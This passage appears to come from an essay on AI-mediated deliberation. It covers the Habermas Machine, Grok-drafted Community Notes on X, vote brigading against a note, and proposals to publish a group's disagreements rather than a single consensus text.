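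Organized voting can also hide a note. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a false post about Jacqueline Kennedy whose author asked more than 160,000 followers on Telegram to vote down the note correcting it. The note had earned helpful status within about three hours and lost it about a day later.

### When acceptance is what matters

All these objections assume that there is a right answer to agree on. For a note on a vaccine trial there is one, and acceptance by both camps is only a stand-in for accuracy. The hospital's decision about its nurses also depends on values. If staff on both sides can accept moving nurses who refuse vaccination to wards with less vulnerable patients, that is a reason to adopt the rule, whether or not any fact makes it the right one. Staff will have to live under the rule, and they are more likely to follow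 one they helped make.

I think this reply is right about policy choices, but it makes the choice of participants very important. The hospital's patients did not take part. The 200 members of the citizens' assembly matched the UK population, but the people most affected by UK asylum policy live elsewhere. Acceptance also counts for less if it rests on a mistake, such as the one about pensions. An organizer could have someone check a statement's factual claims before the group votes on it, as citizens' assemblies do by calling experts.

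Participants in the comparison with human mediators may have preferred one statement to another without wanting a government to act on it. Tessler and colleagues suggest that some people may endorse a statement because it describes the discussion fairly, including the points on which the group still disagrees. That is a sensible reason to endorse a statement, but a minister who took the endorsement as support for a policy would be misreading the result.

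Critics doubt that a system should aim for agreement at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want discussion organized around consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the target, the training data and the voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. A designer who rewards endorsement has already decided that a bland text everyone likes is better than a sharp one that divides the group. The paper concludes that people must also be able to trace and contest how a system used their contributions.

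### Publishing the disagreement

One way to meet that demand is to stop merging everything into one text. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), which builds on the original experiments, suggests that a system like the Habermas Machine could produce statements of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". The group could then vote or negotiate on Y. For the hospital, the published result might look like this:

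> All five of us accept that the hospital should first offer a post away from high-risk patients to a nurse who refuses the vaccine. If no such post exists, three of us would dismiss the nurse, because patients cannot choose who treats them. Two of us would not, because nobody should lose a job over a medical decision about their own body.

This is more useful to the hospital than "dismissal should be a last resort", and easier to check. The two dissenters can say whether the last sentence gives their real reason, and the other three can do the same for theirs. If either side rejects the account of its own view, the system has to try again. Passing this test would show that the text reports the dispute accurately, but not who is right.

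Larger groups need a way to choose which disagreements to report, and *Habermolt* (2026) describes two. Pol.is, an online discussion platform, has people vote on one another's statements and groups those who vote alike, so readers can see where the groups disagree. Fish and colleagues choose a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. In a set of five, a view shared by a fifth of the participants should get about one statement, even if everyone else dislikes it. A system that maximizes overall endorsement would tend to leave that statement out.

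X has moved partway towards letting people revise an AI draft. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted some Community Notes and rewritten them in response to contributors' ratings and comments. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) treats it as an open question whether these exchanges improve the notes. The process still produces a single text, which X either displays or doesn't.

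X could instead publish the notes that only one camp accepts, labelled with how each camp rated them. Readers of notes on the minimum wage would learn that its effect on jobs is disputed and see each side's best source. But a false note about the date of a video would appear as one side's opinion, and the screenshot of the Boston protest shows how quickly such a note can spread. If someone can look up a claim, a checker should settle it before anyone publishes the ratings.
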